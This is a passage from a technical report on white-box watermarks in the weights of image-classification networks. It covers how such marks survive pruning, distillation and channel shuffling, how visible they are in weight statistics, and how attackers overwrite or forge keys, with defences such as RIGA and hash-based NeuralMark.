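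Pruning also disturbs the host vector irregularly, because it removes different weights from different filters. Averaging 64 filters cancels most of this noise. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* has a direct test of averaging in its own scheme, which pools groups of weights before applying the key. The paper removed weights at random from the host layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100:

| Share removed | Detection rate with averaging | Accuracy | Detection rate without averaging | Accuracy |
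|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 69.86% | 90.62% | 71.82% |
| 60% | 99.21% | 43.88% | 78.51% | 57.50% |
| 80% | 99.21% | 9.85% | 69.92% | 16.14% |

With averaging, the network became useless long before the mark did. The paper also found that the original 2017 method resisted random pruning strongly.

In their 2018 test, Nagai and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the bit errors after pruning, but not the classifier's accuracy. They also read the mark immediately after pruning, so they did not test the effect of fine-tuning the remaining weights, which is the next step in the compression method they cite. They did not test rounding the weights to fewer bits because they expected it to do less harm than pruning. Lukas and colleagues later found that rounding did not remove the 2017 mark, which supports this expectation.

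### What error-correcting codes add

Nagai and colleagues remark that an error-correcting code, such as a BCH code, could easily correct two wrong bits out of 256. Such a code adds extra bits to a message so that errors can be found and corrected, and the designer of a BCH code chooses how many errors it can correct. A 255-bit BCH code that corrects two errors carries 239 message bits. One that can correct the seven errors of the fine-tuned ResNet-18 carries 199, and one that can correct AlexNet's 20 errors carries 115. The 66 and 76 errors left by training only the host layer and classifier are too many for any BCH code of this length that carries a useful message.

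An error-correcting code helps only when the owner doesn't know in advance which message to expect. To prove ownership, the owner compares the extracted bits with a known message and counts the matches, so correcting errors adds no evidence.

Comparing strings may also be enough to trace a leak among a modest number of recipients. Suppose the owner gave each of 1,024 recipients a random 256-bit string, and the string read from the leaked copy had 76 wrong bits. It would match the right string in 180 places and the best of the others in about 153 (calculated here), so the owner could pick the closest one. Codes become useful when the message has to hold arbitrary information, such as a date or a licence number, that the owner hasn't kept in a list.

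### Distillation

Nagai and colleagues distilled the marked network into a student with the same architecture, trained from random weights on the same CIFAR-10 images. The student's test error was 8.40%, against 8.05% for the marked network. The student's bit error rate was 0.54, or about 138 wrong bits out of 256, which is what an unmarked network would give.

A better embedding loss could not have passed the mark to the student. The student's final weights depend on its random starting weights, the images and the teacher's outputs, so the teacher's weights affect them only through those outputs. Shuffling the filters of the layer before the host layer, and reordering the host layer's inputs to match, leaves the teacher's outputs unchanged but makes its mark unreadable. With the same starting weights and images, a student trained on the shuffled teacher's outputs would turn out the same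 as one trained on the original's. A mark can therefore reach the student only if it changes the teacher's outputs.

The student model may not have a layer that fits the key. Lukas and colleagues point out that the key requires a layer of a particular shape, so reading the mark from a different architecture isn't defined.

Distill-to-embed is a different matter, because there training starts from the existing weights and includes the embedding loss.

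Nagai and colleagues call distillation a serious attack in theory but doubt its importance in practice, because it requires data very similar to the original training images. Results published by Lukas and colleagues in 2021 only partly support this view. On ImageNet, they needed at least 500,000 images for a successful attack, but the teacher's predictions could replace correct labels, which makes the attack easier. When they used images from a different source, distillation removed the 2017 watermark on CIFAR-10, but they could not train an accurate student on ImageNet.

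Computation is cheap by comparison. Training a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, from scratch on ImageNet took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, or $43 at the cloud prices of the time. Starting the student from a public network trained for another task cut this to 23 hours and about $10. It also cut the number of CIFAR-10 images needed from about 20,000 to 5,000. A thief with plenty of suitable unlabelled images could therefore remove the mark for little money, but one without such images would probably have to keep the marked weights.

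### Reordering the channels

Because the weights are averaged over the host layer's filters, reordering those filters doesn't change the extracted message, but reordering the layer's input channels, the grids it receives from the previous layer, can change it.

In the smallest host layer, the 576 entries of w form 64 blocks of nine, one for each input channel. Shuffling the preceding layer's filters reorders these blocks but not the columns of the key. A random shuffle leaves on average one block in its original position, so each projection behaves like a new random draw, equally likely to be positive or negative, however large its margin was before. The shuffle requires no data or training.

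The shortcuts in a residual network restrict such shuffles, because all layers that feed the same sum must keep the same channel order. This restriction doesn't protect the 2017 host layers, because each is the second of the two layers in its block, and its input comes from the first without passing through a sum.

Published tests seem to disagree about the effect of shuffling neurons. Lukas and colleagues found that a random shuffle removed the marks of DeepSigns but not those of the 2017 method. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, report that the 2017 mark never passed verification after a shuffle. The results probably differ because the two tests shuffled different things. Lukas and colleagues designed their shuffle against DeepSigns, which reads a layer's outputs, so they probably reordered the marked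 layer's own filters. That would not affect the 2017 mark, because the method averages over those filters. Li, Wang and Zhu marked two successive layers, so reordering the filters of the earlier one also reorders the inputs of the later one.

Nagai and colleagues warned in 2018 that someone could also convert a network into one with a different structure but the same behaviour, which might make the mark impossible to detect. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers showed in 2023 that rearrangements which preserve a network's function can make white-box marks unreadable.

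### Putting the neurons back in order

The owner can undo a shuffle by recognising each neuron, which in a convolutional layer means a filter and the channel it produces. Li and colleagues recognise neurons by their outputs, because a neuron's output on a given image doesn't depend on the order of the neurons in earlier layers, but ordinary images don't distinguish neurons reliably enough. The method put only 1.0% of the neurons back in the right place with training images and 2.3% with random noise.

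They therefore construct special images, called triggers, in four steps:

1. Collect the layer's outputs on the training data and choose two typical levels, here 0 and 2.5.
2. Give each neuron its own code of 160 symbols, each standing for one of the two levels. The codes come from an error-correcting code, so that a neuron remains recognisable even if up to 40% of its symbols are wrong.
3. For each of the 160 positions, adjust an image until every neuron's output on it is close to the level that its code prescribes. The network's weights stay fixed.
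4. To check a suspect network, run the 160 triggers through it, turn each neuron's outputs into a code, and give the neuron the position of the closest code on file.

These triggers restored 98.4% of the neurons after a random shuffle. A second set, which Li and colleagues also fitted to three fine-tuned and three pruned copies of the network, did about as well after a plain shuffle and much better when the attacker had also changed the weights. For the 2017 method on ResNet-18, averaged over three image collections, the share of successful verifications rose from zero to:

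| What the attacker did | Triggers fitted to the original only | Triggers fitted to altered copies too |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled the neurons | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuned and shuffled | 69.4% | 90.3% |
| Pruned and shuffled | 54.4% | 74.3% |

The alignment can be imperfect. With an average margin of 7.6 and a host vector of length about 6.7, misplacing six of the 64 input channels would flip fewer than 1% of the bits, by this report's calculation. The method recovers the channel order without using the watermark key, so it doesn't raise the chance of a false match.

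Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also rescale the weights from one layer to the next, which changes the neurons' outputs. They suggest normalising the weights first or using few output levels. The method also assumes the suspect network still has the same neurons as the original, so added neurons would interfere with reading the message.

### CANON

CANON, the recovery method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2026, deals with extra neurons by relying on the limits on adding channels without changing the network's answers. An added channel has to be inactive, duplicate an existing channel or cancel out against others in every later layer that receives it.

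Jiang and colleagues' method, CANON, runs the suspect network on a set of probe images, which can be synthetic or public, and records how strongly each channel responds to each image. It groups channels that are active on the same probes and have proportional responses. If a group's combined effect on every later layer is close to zero, CANON deletes the group. Otherwise it merges the group into a single channel. It then rewrites all the layers that receive these channels, and keeps the channel order consistent wherever the network adds or joins the outputs of several layers.

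The method assumes that the network's computation is regular enough for software to trace which layer feeds which, and that the defender has the weights and can run the network. CANON can pass its corrections only through convolutional and fully connected layers. It stops at components that mix channels in other ways, such as the attention layers of transformers. This limit doesn't matter for the networks of 2017, but it excludes many of the models vendors now license.

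Jiang and colleagues tested the 2017 method and eight other white-box schemes on four image networks (ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet) trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and repeated the tests on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100. For the 2017 method, the rearrangements reduced the share of matching bits from 1.0 to between 0.40 and 0.61, which is about what chance gives. CANON restored it to 1.0 in every case. It left untampered networks unchanged and usually took well under a minute.

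The figure of 1.0 depends on a clean copy of the original network. After CANON removes the extra channels, Jiang and colleagues compare the remaining channels' weights with those of the clean copy to restore the original order, then read the mark. When they applied the key without this step, the match stayed between 0.42 and 0.60. In a milder test on ResNet-18, without deliberate shuffling or rescaling, it returned to 1.0 without the clean copy for three of the five kinds of rearrangement. Jiang and colleagues stress that recovery needs no original model, but this is true only of removing the extra channels.

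An owner normally has the original, so needing it is no great practical burden, but it does reduce what the watermark contributes. In these tests the recovered weights matched the clean copy's with an error of 0.0000. Agreement that close across tens of thousands of weights already shows copying, whether or not they carry a message. An owner who had kept every recipient's marked copy could probably identify the source of a leak by the same comparison.

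The mark would be more useful if the thief had also fine-tuned the network, so that its weights no longer exactly matched the original's. Jiang and colleagues tested only rearrangements that left accuracy unchanged. Fine-tuning would also disturb the exact proportions that CANON uses to recognise duplicated channels, and how much fine-tuning CANON tolerates is an open question.

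## Whether the watermark shows in the weights

A thief without the key can still look at the weights. If they look unusual, the thief learns that the network carries a mark, and perhaps which layer holds it, and can attack that layer. A thief who only suspects a mark can attack every layer, but that does more damage to the network.

### The 2017 histograms

Uchida and colleagues plotted the distribution of all 36,864 weights in the smallest host layer, with and without a 256-bit watermark, for each of their three keys.

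The direct key assigns each bit to one of the 576 averaged weights, so about 44% of the layer's weights belong to a marked position. Training must make the averages at those positions large, which adds a peak near 2 to the histogram. The peak appears on only one side because the payload was all ones.

The difference key uses two averaged weights per bit, or up to 512 of the 576. The final embedding loss corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 between a bit's two averaged weights, so each moves roughly 1.4 from their midpoint (calculated here). In the histogram, most weights have moved away from zero, some up and some down.

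The random key spreads every bit over all 576 averaged weights, and the resulting histogram looks much like that of the unmarked network. Uchida and colleagues considered this a security advantage, since the other two keys could reveal that a mark exists. But they compared the plots by eye, for one network and one payload, and left steganalysis, the systematic search for hidden data, to future work.

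### Why the weights spread out

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the method changes the statistics of the weights enough to reveal the mark and its length. They used the length to remove the mark by overwriting it.

Li and colleagues set out the reasoning in their survey. The embedding loss pushes every projection away from zero. All rows of the key have the same statistics, so it is enough to look at one row x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of its projection:

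$$\Big|\sum_i x_i w_i\Big|^2\le \sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i w_i^2\approx M\sum_i w_i^2$$

The last step holds because the M entries of x have variance 1, so their squares add up to about M. If the entries of w average zero, the sum of their squares is M times their variance. A large projection therefore requires the entries of w to have a large enough variance.

Taken alone, this inequality proves little. For a margin of 7.6, the average in the 256-bit network, it only requires a host vector longer than 7.6/24, or about 0.32. The unmarked host vector already has a length of about 2. The variance has to rise because one host vector must satisfy all the bits at once, and the key's rows point in nearly perpendicular directions. Gardner's formula, which gives the best margin for a given payload, can be turned round to find the shortest host vector that gives every bit a margin of 7.6 (calculated here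 for M = 576):

| Payload | Shortest host vector | Typical size of one averaged weight |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| 128 bits | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| 256 bits | 6.7 | 0.28 |
| 512 bits | 13.6 | 0.57 |

In the unmarked network, a typical averaged weight is about 0.08. Between 128 and 512 bits, the required length of the host vector grows almost in proportion to the payload. This fits Wang and Kerschbaum's finding, according to the survey, that the standard deviation of the weights grows roughly linearly with the number of bits in the mark. A 64-bit mark would be much harder to notice, because the host vector need not be much longer than an ordinary one.

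To detect the watermark from the variance, an inspector has to know what the variance would have been without it. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González point out that other layers of the same network may show what shape the distribution should have, but not its scale, which can differ from layer to layer. If the marked weights still follow a bell curve, only wider, someone who doesn't know the normal width can't tell that they are marked. An inspector who has unmarked networks of the same kind can learn the normal width from them.

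### What Adam changes

The 2017 network was trained by gradient descent with momentum. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González show that training with Adam, which many people use instead, can make the same watermark far more visible in the weights.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It then moves the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}+\epsilon}$$

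where η is the learning rate, $\bar g$ the average gradient, $\overline{g^2}$ the average squared gradient and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is steady, the top and the square root below have the same size, and the ratio is close to 1 or −1. The weight then moves by η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. With plain gradient descent, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.1 moves a hundred times as far as one with 0.001. With Adam, both move equally far.

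The embedding loss produces such steady gradients. Early in embedding, when the payload is all ones, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the sum of the key's entries for that weight's position. For a random key these sums follow a bell curve, so under gradient descent the weights move at different speeds and their changes also follow a bell curve. Adam's updates depend only on the sign of each sum, so about half the weights move up and half move down, all at nearly the same speed. If most weights start near zero, their histogram splits into two spikes.

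Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González tested this on FFDNet, a convolutional network that removes noise from images. They trained it without a mark, then embedded 256 bits, all ones, in its second layer by training further at a learning rate of 0.000001 until every bit was correct. With Adam, a random key and λ = 1, this took 32,140 steps. A weight that moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step would have changed by 0.0321, and the histogram of weight changes had spikes at about ±0.0312. The original weights had a standard deviation of about 0.035, so these changes were about as large as a typical weight.

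The table uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distributions of the weights before and after marking. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The scale-free version ignores changes in width, which suits an inspector who knows only the distribution's expected shape. Image quality is in decibels on the Kodak24 photographs, where higher is better and the unmarked network scored 32.13. For "perpendicular" keys, the owner has made the rows exactly perpendicular to each other and of length 1.

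| Optimiser | Key | λ | Divergence | Scale-free divergence | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Random | 5 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 31.66 |
| Gradient descent | Perpendicular | 20 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 32.03 |
| Adam | Random | 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.088 | 32.13 |
| Adam | Random | 1 | 0.278 | 0.211 | 32.10 |
| Adam | Perpendicular | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 32.15 |
| Adam | Perpendicular | 10 | 0.812 | 0.471 | 32.10 |
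| Adam with rotation | Random | 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 32.15 |
| Adam with rotation | Random | 1 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 32.08 |
| Adam with rotation | Perpendicular | 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 32.14 |
| Adam with rotation | Perpendicular | 10 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 32.09 |

These divergences are measured against a smooth curve fitted to the original weights. The original weights have a divergence of 0.018 from that curve, so values near 0.02 mean almost no visible change.

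Adam does not always make the watermark conspicuous. With a perpendicular key and λ = 0.5, the result is about as inconspicuous as with gradient descent. The denoising task's gradients vary from batch to batch, and when λ is small, this noise makes up more of the average of squared gradients in Adam's denominator, so the watermark no longer moves every weight at the full rate. The histogram of weight changes still had side spikes at every λ tested, but seeing them requires a copy of the weights from before the embedding.

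### Rotating the weights

The remedy of Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González, Block-Orthonormal Projections, lets the owner keep Adam. At each training step, the owner

1. multiplies the layer's weights and their gradients by a secret matrix, which amounts to a rotation;
2. runs Adam on the rotated weights with the rotated gradients;
3. rotates the result back.

Adam still moves the rotated weights at nearly equal speeds. But each actual weight is a combination of thousands of rotated ones, so its change is the sum of many small increases and decreases, and such sums form a bell curve. The rotation matrix is separate from the watermark key, and the owner doesn't need it to read the message.

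Rotating all of the layer's 82,944 weights together would need a matrix with nearly 7 billion entries. The paper instead splits the weights into 12 blocks and rotates each with the same matrix of about 48 million entries (both counts calculated here). In the table, this lowers the divergence to the level of gradient descent, with the same image quality as ordinary Adam.

Hiding which layer is marked also makes the watermark harder to remove without lowering image quality. When the researchers pruned 82% of the marked layer's weights, 2% of the watermark's bits were wrong and image quality fell to about 25 decibels. An attacker who doesn't know the layer has to prune every layer to damage the watermark as much, which lowered the quality to below 18 decibels. However, the evidence is for one layer of one denoising network, and a low divergence only shows that the overall histogram looks normal.

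### How a clean histogram can hide a mark

The same experiments help explain why the 2017 histogram showed no sign of the watermark, although later work found one. The embedding loss shifts every filter by the same pattern. A histogram of all the weights mixes this pattern with the differences between filters, which may be much larger.

In the run with gradient descent and a perpendicular key, the individual weights had a variance of about 0.0012. The paper's formula gives the mark's contribution as about 0.00003, which raises their standard deviation by just over 1%. The predicted final variance was 0.001193, and the measured value was 0.001192. If the 96 filters were otherwise unrelated, the weights averaged across them had a variance of about 0.000012 before embedding, so adding 0.00003 nearly doubles the standard deviation of those averages (calculated here).

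The mark is therefore much easier to see in the averaged weights than in the individual ones, and anyone can average the filters without the key. By the estimates above, the typical averaged weight in the 2017 network also rose from about 0.08 to 0.28. With a random key and gradient descent, the shape of the histogram barely changes, so the early claim is fair as a description of that plot, but it doesn't follow that the mark leaves no trace. The claim also fails for some networks marked with Adam, where the trace is visible even in the plot.

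### A detector trained on many networks

A trained classifier can pick up patterns that a histogram doesn't show. Wang and Kerschbaum tested this in the RIGA paper using an attack that Kerschbaum had proposed earlier with other colleagues. They trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks with the same architecture and data. They then trained a detector to tell the two kinds apart from the weights of the layer used for the watermark, and tested it on 100 new networks of each kind.

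For a fully connected layer of a small digit classifier, the detector's accuracy rose above 95% for the 2017 method, DeepSigns, and RIGA without its hiding step. DeepSigns, which reads its message from activations, changed the weights least of the three, but its watermark was still detectable.

This attacker is stronger than most thieves because it knows the training data, the exact architecture and the layer that holds the mark, and can train two thousand networks. The networks in these tests were also trained with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0001, so some of the 95% for the 2017 method may come from the pattern Adam leaves in the weights. The figure is therefore weak evidence about a mark embedded by gradient descent in a convolutional layer.

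### RIGA

RIGA answers the detector by training the host network against one. It involves three networks:

- the host network, which learns its task and carries the mark;
- an extractor, which replaces the linear key X and turns the marked layer's weights into the message;
- a detector, which tries to tell the host's weights from those of unmarked networks.

The extractor and the detector are both simple networks with three fully connected layers. For a convolutional layer, the extractor takes the averaged filters as input, as in the 2017 method. The detector takes the weights sorted by size, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

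Before embedding, the owner trains 500 unmarked networks for the same task and keeps the weights of the layer in question. The three networks then take turns to learn. The detector learns to output a number near 1 for the stored weights and near 0 for the host's. The extractor learns to output the payload for the host's weights and, for the same reason as in DICTION, a different random message for each set of stored weights. The host network then takes a step to reduce

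$$E=E_0+0.01\,E_{\text{wm}}-0.1\,\log D(w)$$

where $E_0$ is the task loss, $E_{\text{wm}}$ the distance between the extracted message and the payload, and $D(w)$ the detector's output for the host's weights. The last term is large when the detector is confident that the host carries a mark, so it pushes the weights back towards the ordinary range. In other words, it penalises whatever the detector currently finds unusual.

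Wang and Kerschbaum derive the detector from the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one distribution into another. They limit the size of the detector's weights, as that derivation requires. But they print the logarithmic training formulas of the original generative adversarial networks, so the link to the distance is weaker than the derivation implies.

With the hiding term, the attacker's detector rarely exceeded 60% accuracy for any of the three methods. The term doesn't depend on RIGA's extractor, so an owner could add it to the 2017 loss and keep the linear key. Wang and Kerschbaum report similar results for a convolutional layer of a face classifier and for a recurrent network that classifies reviews.

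They call 60% accuracy only slightly better than guessing. On 200 test networks, guessing gives 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a single result of 60% would be nearly three standard deviations above chance (calculated here). The weights therefore probably still contain some trace of the watermark. The tests also use only one kind of attacker, similar to the detector that the host was trained to fool, and a detector of another design might do better.

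RIGA reduced accuracy only slightly in the runs described earlier, but it requires training 500 extra networks. At $43 each, the figure Lukas and colleagues gave for training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, these would cost about $21,500. The method is impractical for a model that takes weeks to train. A smaller collection might be enough, but the RIGA paper doesn't test one.

RIGA's 256-bit mark kept all its bits when an attacker trained a second mark of 256 or 512 bits into the same layer, while the 2017 mark did not survive such an attack.

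### Fixing the marked weights in advance

In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) avoid the extra loss term by writing the message into a secret set of weights before training and never updating them. The rest of the network learns its task while those weights stay fixed.

The secret key consists of the positions of these weights and a sequence of random numbers, one for each position. Each bit gets S positions, where S is the spreading factor. The owner copies the S random numbers into the network to embed a 1, or copies them with their signs reversed to embed a 0. To read the bit, the owner multiplies the weights by the original random numbers and adds up the products. The sum is positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, so the owner always recovers the right message if the network hasn't been modified since embedding.

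Larger numbers survive later changes better but stand out more. Tondi and colleagues therefore fix the average size γ of the marked weights and look for the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from ordinary weights. They assume that ordinary weights follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If its scale is s, and f is the distribution of the marked weights, the divergence is

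$$\int f(w)\log f(w)\,dw+\log(2s)+\frac{\gamma}{s}$$

The last two terms are constants once γ is fixed. The remaining term is the negative entropy of f, so the best f has the largest entropy among symmetric distributions with mean absolute value γ. This is again a Laplace distribution, with scale γ. The owner only has to draw the random numbers from it.

If γ equals s, the marked weights have the same distribution as ordinary ones. If γ is C times s, the divergence is C − 1 − log C, or about 0.09 for C = 1.5 and 0.31 for C = 2 (calculated here). At C = 1, Tondi and colleagues measured divergences of 0.066, 0.018 and 0.090 between marked and unmarked weights in the three layers they inspected. These values are small, and they are above zero partly because the Laplace curve is an approximation. The owner needs to know the scale of ordinary weights in the chosen layers, which can be measured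 from one unmarked network, whereas RIGA uses 500 unmarked networks.

The experiments used payloads of 256, 1,024 and 2,048 bits in two kinds of convolutional network. The loss of accuracy depended on how much of a layer the watermark filled. An XceptionNet trained to tell generated faces from real ones had an error of 0.55% without a watermark. Most marked versions had errors between 0.4% and 1.3%, including one with 2,048 bits. But with 1,024 bits and a spreading factor of 18, the watermark took up 70% of the weights in two layers, and the error rose to 4.4%.

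DenseNet169 has much larger layers. On traffic signs, its error was 6.12% without a watermark and between 3.69% and 6.79% with one. On CIFAR-10, all the marked versions had errors near 14%, compared with 19.67% for the unmarked network. Tondi and colleagues attribute the gain to a regularising effect. But the unmarked network was a weak baseline, with more than twice the error of the small 2017 network, so other forms of regularisation might have helped as much.

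A smaller C makes the watermark harder to detect in the weights but less robust. Tondi and colleagues embedded 1,024 bits in the CIFAR-10 network with a spreading factor of 25 and retrained it on traffic signs. After retraining, 1.17% of the bits were wrong at C = 1 and none were wrong at C = 2. Increasing the spreading factor to 40 at C = 1 reduced the errors to 0.48% without making the individual weights larger. In their comparison on a smaller DenseNet, the 2017 method had a bit error rate above 17% after every such change of task.

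The message must be set before training starts, so an owner who wants a different message for each customer would need a separate training run for each. The 2017 method, by contrast, can add the mark to a finished network.

Tondi and colleagues judged covertness by histograms and divergences, and did not train a detector on marked and unmarked networks. Frozen weights can also differ from ordinary ones in ways that matching the distribution doesn't hide. Training moves ordinary weights until small changes to them no longer reduce the loss much, but it never adjusts the frozen ones. A thief with suitable data could measure how the loss responds to each weight and look for those that training seems not to have adjusted. Tondi and colleagues name this kind of sensitivity analysis as a possible attack and leave it to future work.

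## Second watermarks and false ownership claims

A thief can claim ownership of a model without finding the owner's watermark. The thief can overwrite the owner's message with a new one, or leave the weights unchanged and forge a key that extracts a chosen message from them. Either way, the owner and the thief may both have a matching key.

### Overwriting the original method

Nagai and colleagues embedded a 256-bit watermark in one of three layers, then trained the network on CIFAR-10 again while embedding a second message in the same layer with a new random key. A 256-bit second message flipped 30.9% of the owner's bits in the smallest layer (M = 576), 8.6% in the middle one (M = 1,152) and 0.4% in the largest (M = 2,304). A 2,048-bit second message flipped 52.7%, 50.7% and 35.5%, respectively.

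The stolen network lost almost no accuracy in the attack. With the attacker's mark in the largest layer, the test error was between 7.92% and 7.96%, compared with 7.92% with the owner's mark alone. With the attacker's mark in the middle layer, the error was between 7.35% and 7.61%, lower than the 7.98% before the attack, probably because the network had trained for longer.

The pattern follows from the small overlap between two random keys in M dimensions. Embedding the attacker's message adds a combination of the attacker's key rows to the host vector. Each of these rows has an overlap of only about √M with each of the owner's rows, compared with about M with itself. If the attacker's payload is T′ bits, the T′ small overlaps partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √(T′M). The owner's signal is proportional to M, so the relative disturbance is about √(T′/M). The damage should therefore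 depend mainly on T′/M.

The table sorts the twelve results by that ratio, with the attacker's payload in brackets. The last column is this report's estimate of the share of the owner's bits that flip when the attacker writes a message with the shortest possible change to the host vector. Gardner's formula gives that change, and the margin rule gives the share of bits it flips, assuming that both marks have the same margin.

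| T′/M | Smallest layer | Middle layer | Largest layer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | | | 0.4% (256) | 0.2% |
| 0.22 | | 8.6% (256) | 6.6% (512) | 3% |
| 0.44 | 30.9% (256) | 23.8% (512) | 19.9% (1,024) | 13% |
| 0.89 | 41.0% (512) | 42.9% (1,024) | 35.5% (2,048) | 29% |
| 1.78 | 51.1% (1,024) | 50.7% (2,048) | | 47% |
| 3.56 | 52.7% (2,048) | | | no solution |

The measured rates within each row are fairly close, even though M varies up to fourfold between layers. The estimates rise in the same way but are too low, partly because the owner's mark also disturbs the attacker's bits, so the attacker's training has to move the host vector further. Allowing for this raises the estimate for 256 bits in the smallest layer from 13% to about 18% (calculated here). Another reason is that training is unlikely to find the shortest possible change.

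The owner can choose a layer with a large M, but the attacker chooses T′ and can increase it. The attacker's message can erase the owner's without being readable itself. In the smallest layer, a 2,048-bit message erased the owner's, although over a quarter of its bits come out wrong even when it is the only mark.

Some of the damaged marks remain useful as evidence. After the 256-bit attack on the smallest layer, 177 of the owner's 256 bits (69%) still matched, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. This is well below the strict threshold of about 88%, but it might persuade an examiner who knew that the owner had fixed the key in advance.

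Nagai and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the host layer, and they recommended keeping its location secret along with the key. An attacker who doesn't know it could mark every layer, which they expected to take much more computation. Doing so may reduce accuracy only slightly. When *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* marked all the layers of a ResNet-18 with its own scheme, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.86%, compared with 76.23% without a mark.

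### Fitting a key to a finished network

Overwriting takes training data and computation, but forging a key for the 2017 method takes almost none of either. The owner fixes the key X and trains the network until the host vector w gives the right bits, whereas a forger can leave w unchanged and adjust X. Each bit has its own row of M numbers in X, and the projection of w onto that row only needs the right sign. For a 256-bit payload in the smallest layer, the forger can choose 147,456 numbers to satisfy 256 conditions.

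A forger can construct a key that extracts any chosen payload from a network's existing weights, without using gradient descent. Suppose the host vector is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and the forger wants a 1. A random key row (1, 2, −1) gives 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, which reads as 0. Reversing the row's signs gives 0.3, which reads as 1. The forger can correct every wrong bit this way in one pass through the key, whether or not the network already has a watermark.

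The chance-match calculation doesn't protect the owner here, because it assumes the key is independent of the weights. Inspecting the forged key may not reveal the forgery either, since a row of normal draws still looks like a row of normal draws after its signs are reversed.

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) demonstrated the attack by freezing a marked network's weights and training a new key for a counterfeit payload. The check accepted every 256-bit counterfeit. The counterfeit projections had a different distribution from the genuine ones, but that difference disappears once the check reduces each projection to a bit.

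An examiner could look at the projections before they become bits, but a careful forger can imitate those too. In the 256-bit network, the average margin is at most about 1.1 times the length of the host vector w. The forger can give a random key row that margin by adding a small multiple of w, which changes a typical entry by about 0.05, compared with the entries' standard deviation of 1 (calculated here). Examined one row at a time, the forged key is practically indistinguishable from an honest random key.

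Other groups have repeated the result. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) assumed an attacker who had all of the network except the marked weights, and still got a new signature to match at 100% against the 2017 method. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, forged keys matched 100% of the counterfeit bits in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The same attack succeeded completely against a 2024 scheme that adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings.

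A matching key is evidence of who trained a network only if something else shows that the key's owner couldn't have fitted it to the weights.

### Tying the key to something

The 2019 paper also proposed a defence called a passport, a secret input that certain layers of the network use to calculate some of their parameters. A wrong passport immediately lowers the network's accuracy, which would count against a forger's claim to own the model.

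The 2023 attack showed that passports can be forged too. In *CHIP* (2025), forged passports for four earlier schemes all gave about the same accuracy as an unprotected network. According to *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, another passport scheme had already added a hash function in 2023 to connect the passport to the watermark, on the grounds that a link to accuracy isn't enough.

A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Changing the input slightly changes about half of the output bits unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. NeuralMark, the scheme that *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* proposes, applies this idea to marks in the weights:

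1. The owner draws a random key K, as in 2017.
2. A standard hash function, SHAKE-256, turns K into the payload b. The owner no longer chooses the message.
3. The owner lays out the weights of a chosen layer as one long list and writes b repeatedly alongside it. Weights next to a 1 stay in the list, and weights next to a 0 drop out. The owner repeats this on the shortened list, for four rounds in the image networks.
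4. The remaining weights are averaged in groups, so that there is one average for each number in a row of the key.
5. Training embeds b in these averages with the 2017 loss, using K as the key.
6. To check a suspect network, an examiner repeats steps 2 to 4 and reads the bits. The claim passes only if enough bits match and the hash of K really is b.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* illustrates the filter with 16 weights. After one round, an owner with b = 1010 keeps weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and an attacker with b = 0110 keeps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15, so the two sets have four weights in common. After a second round, the owner keeps 1, 5, 9 and 13 and the attacker keeps 3, 6, 11 and 14, so they have none in common.

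A forger can no longer correct a wrong bit by reversing a row, because the changed key has a different hash. The payload changes, and so does the set of weights that the filter selects. All that remains is to try new keys, each of which matches about half the bits. The probability of reaching the threshold with one try is around 2⁻¹²⁸. (The 2026 conference version of the paper raised the threshold slightly, from 88.28% to 88.29%, which means 227 matching bits instead of 226.)

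The paper's forging test is weaker evidence than this argument because it used only random counterfeit payloads, which matched at chance level, as expected. The evidence that a cleverer forger would also fail is the hash function's long record outside watermarking.

### Why the payload must choose the weights

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* shows that hashing the key does not prevent forgery if the owner can choose the secret set of weights separately. A forger can use the identity matrix as the key, so that each bit is the sign of one selected weight. The forger hashes this key to get a payload, then searches the layer for weights with matching signs and claims them as the secret selection. The bits match and the hash is correct, although the forger never trained anything.

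A claimant who can choose which weights to use after seeing them can exploit that choice to support a false claim. NeuralMark prevents this by using a hash to select the weights. An examiner should be equally suspicious of any other choice left to the claimant, such as the order of the channels in a shuffled copy.

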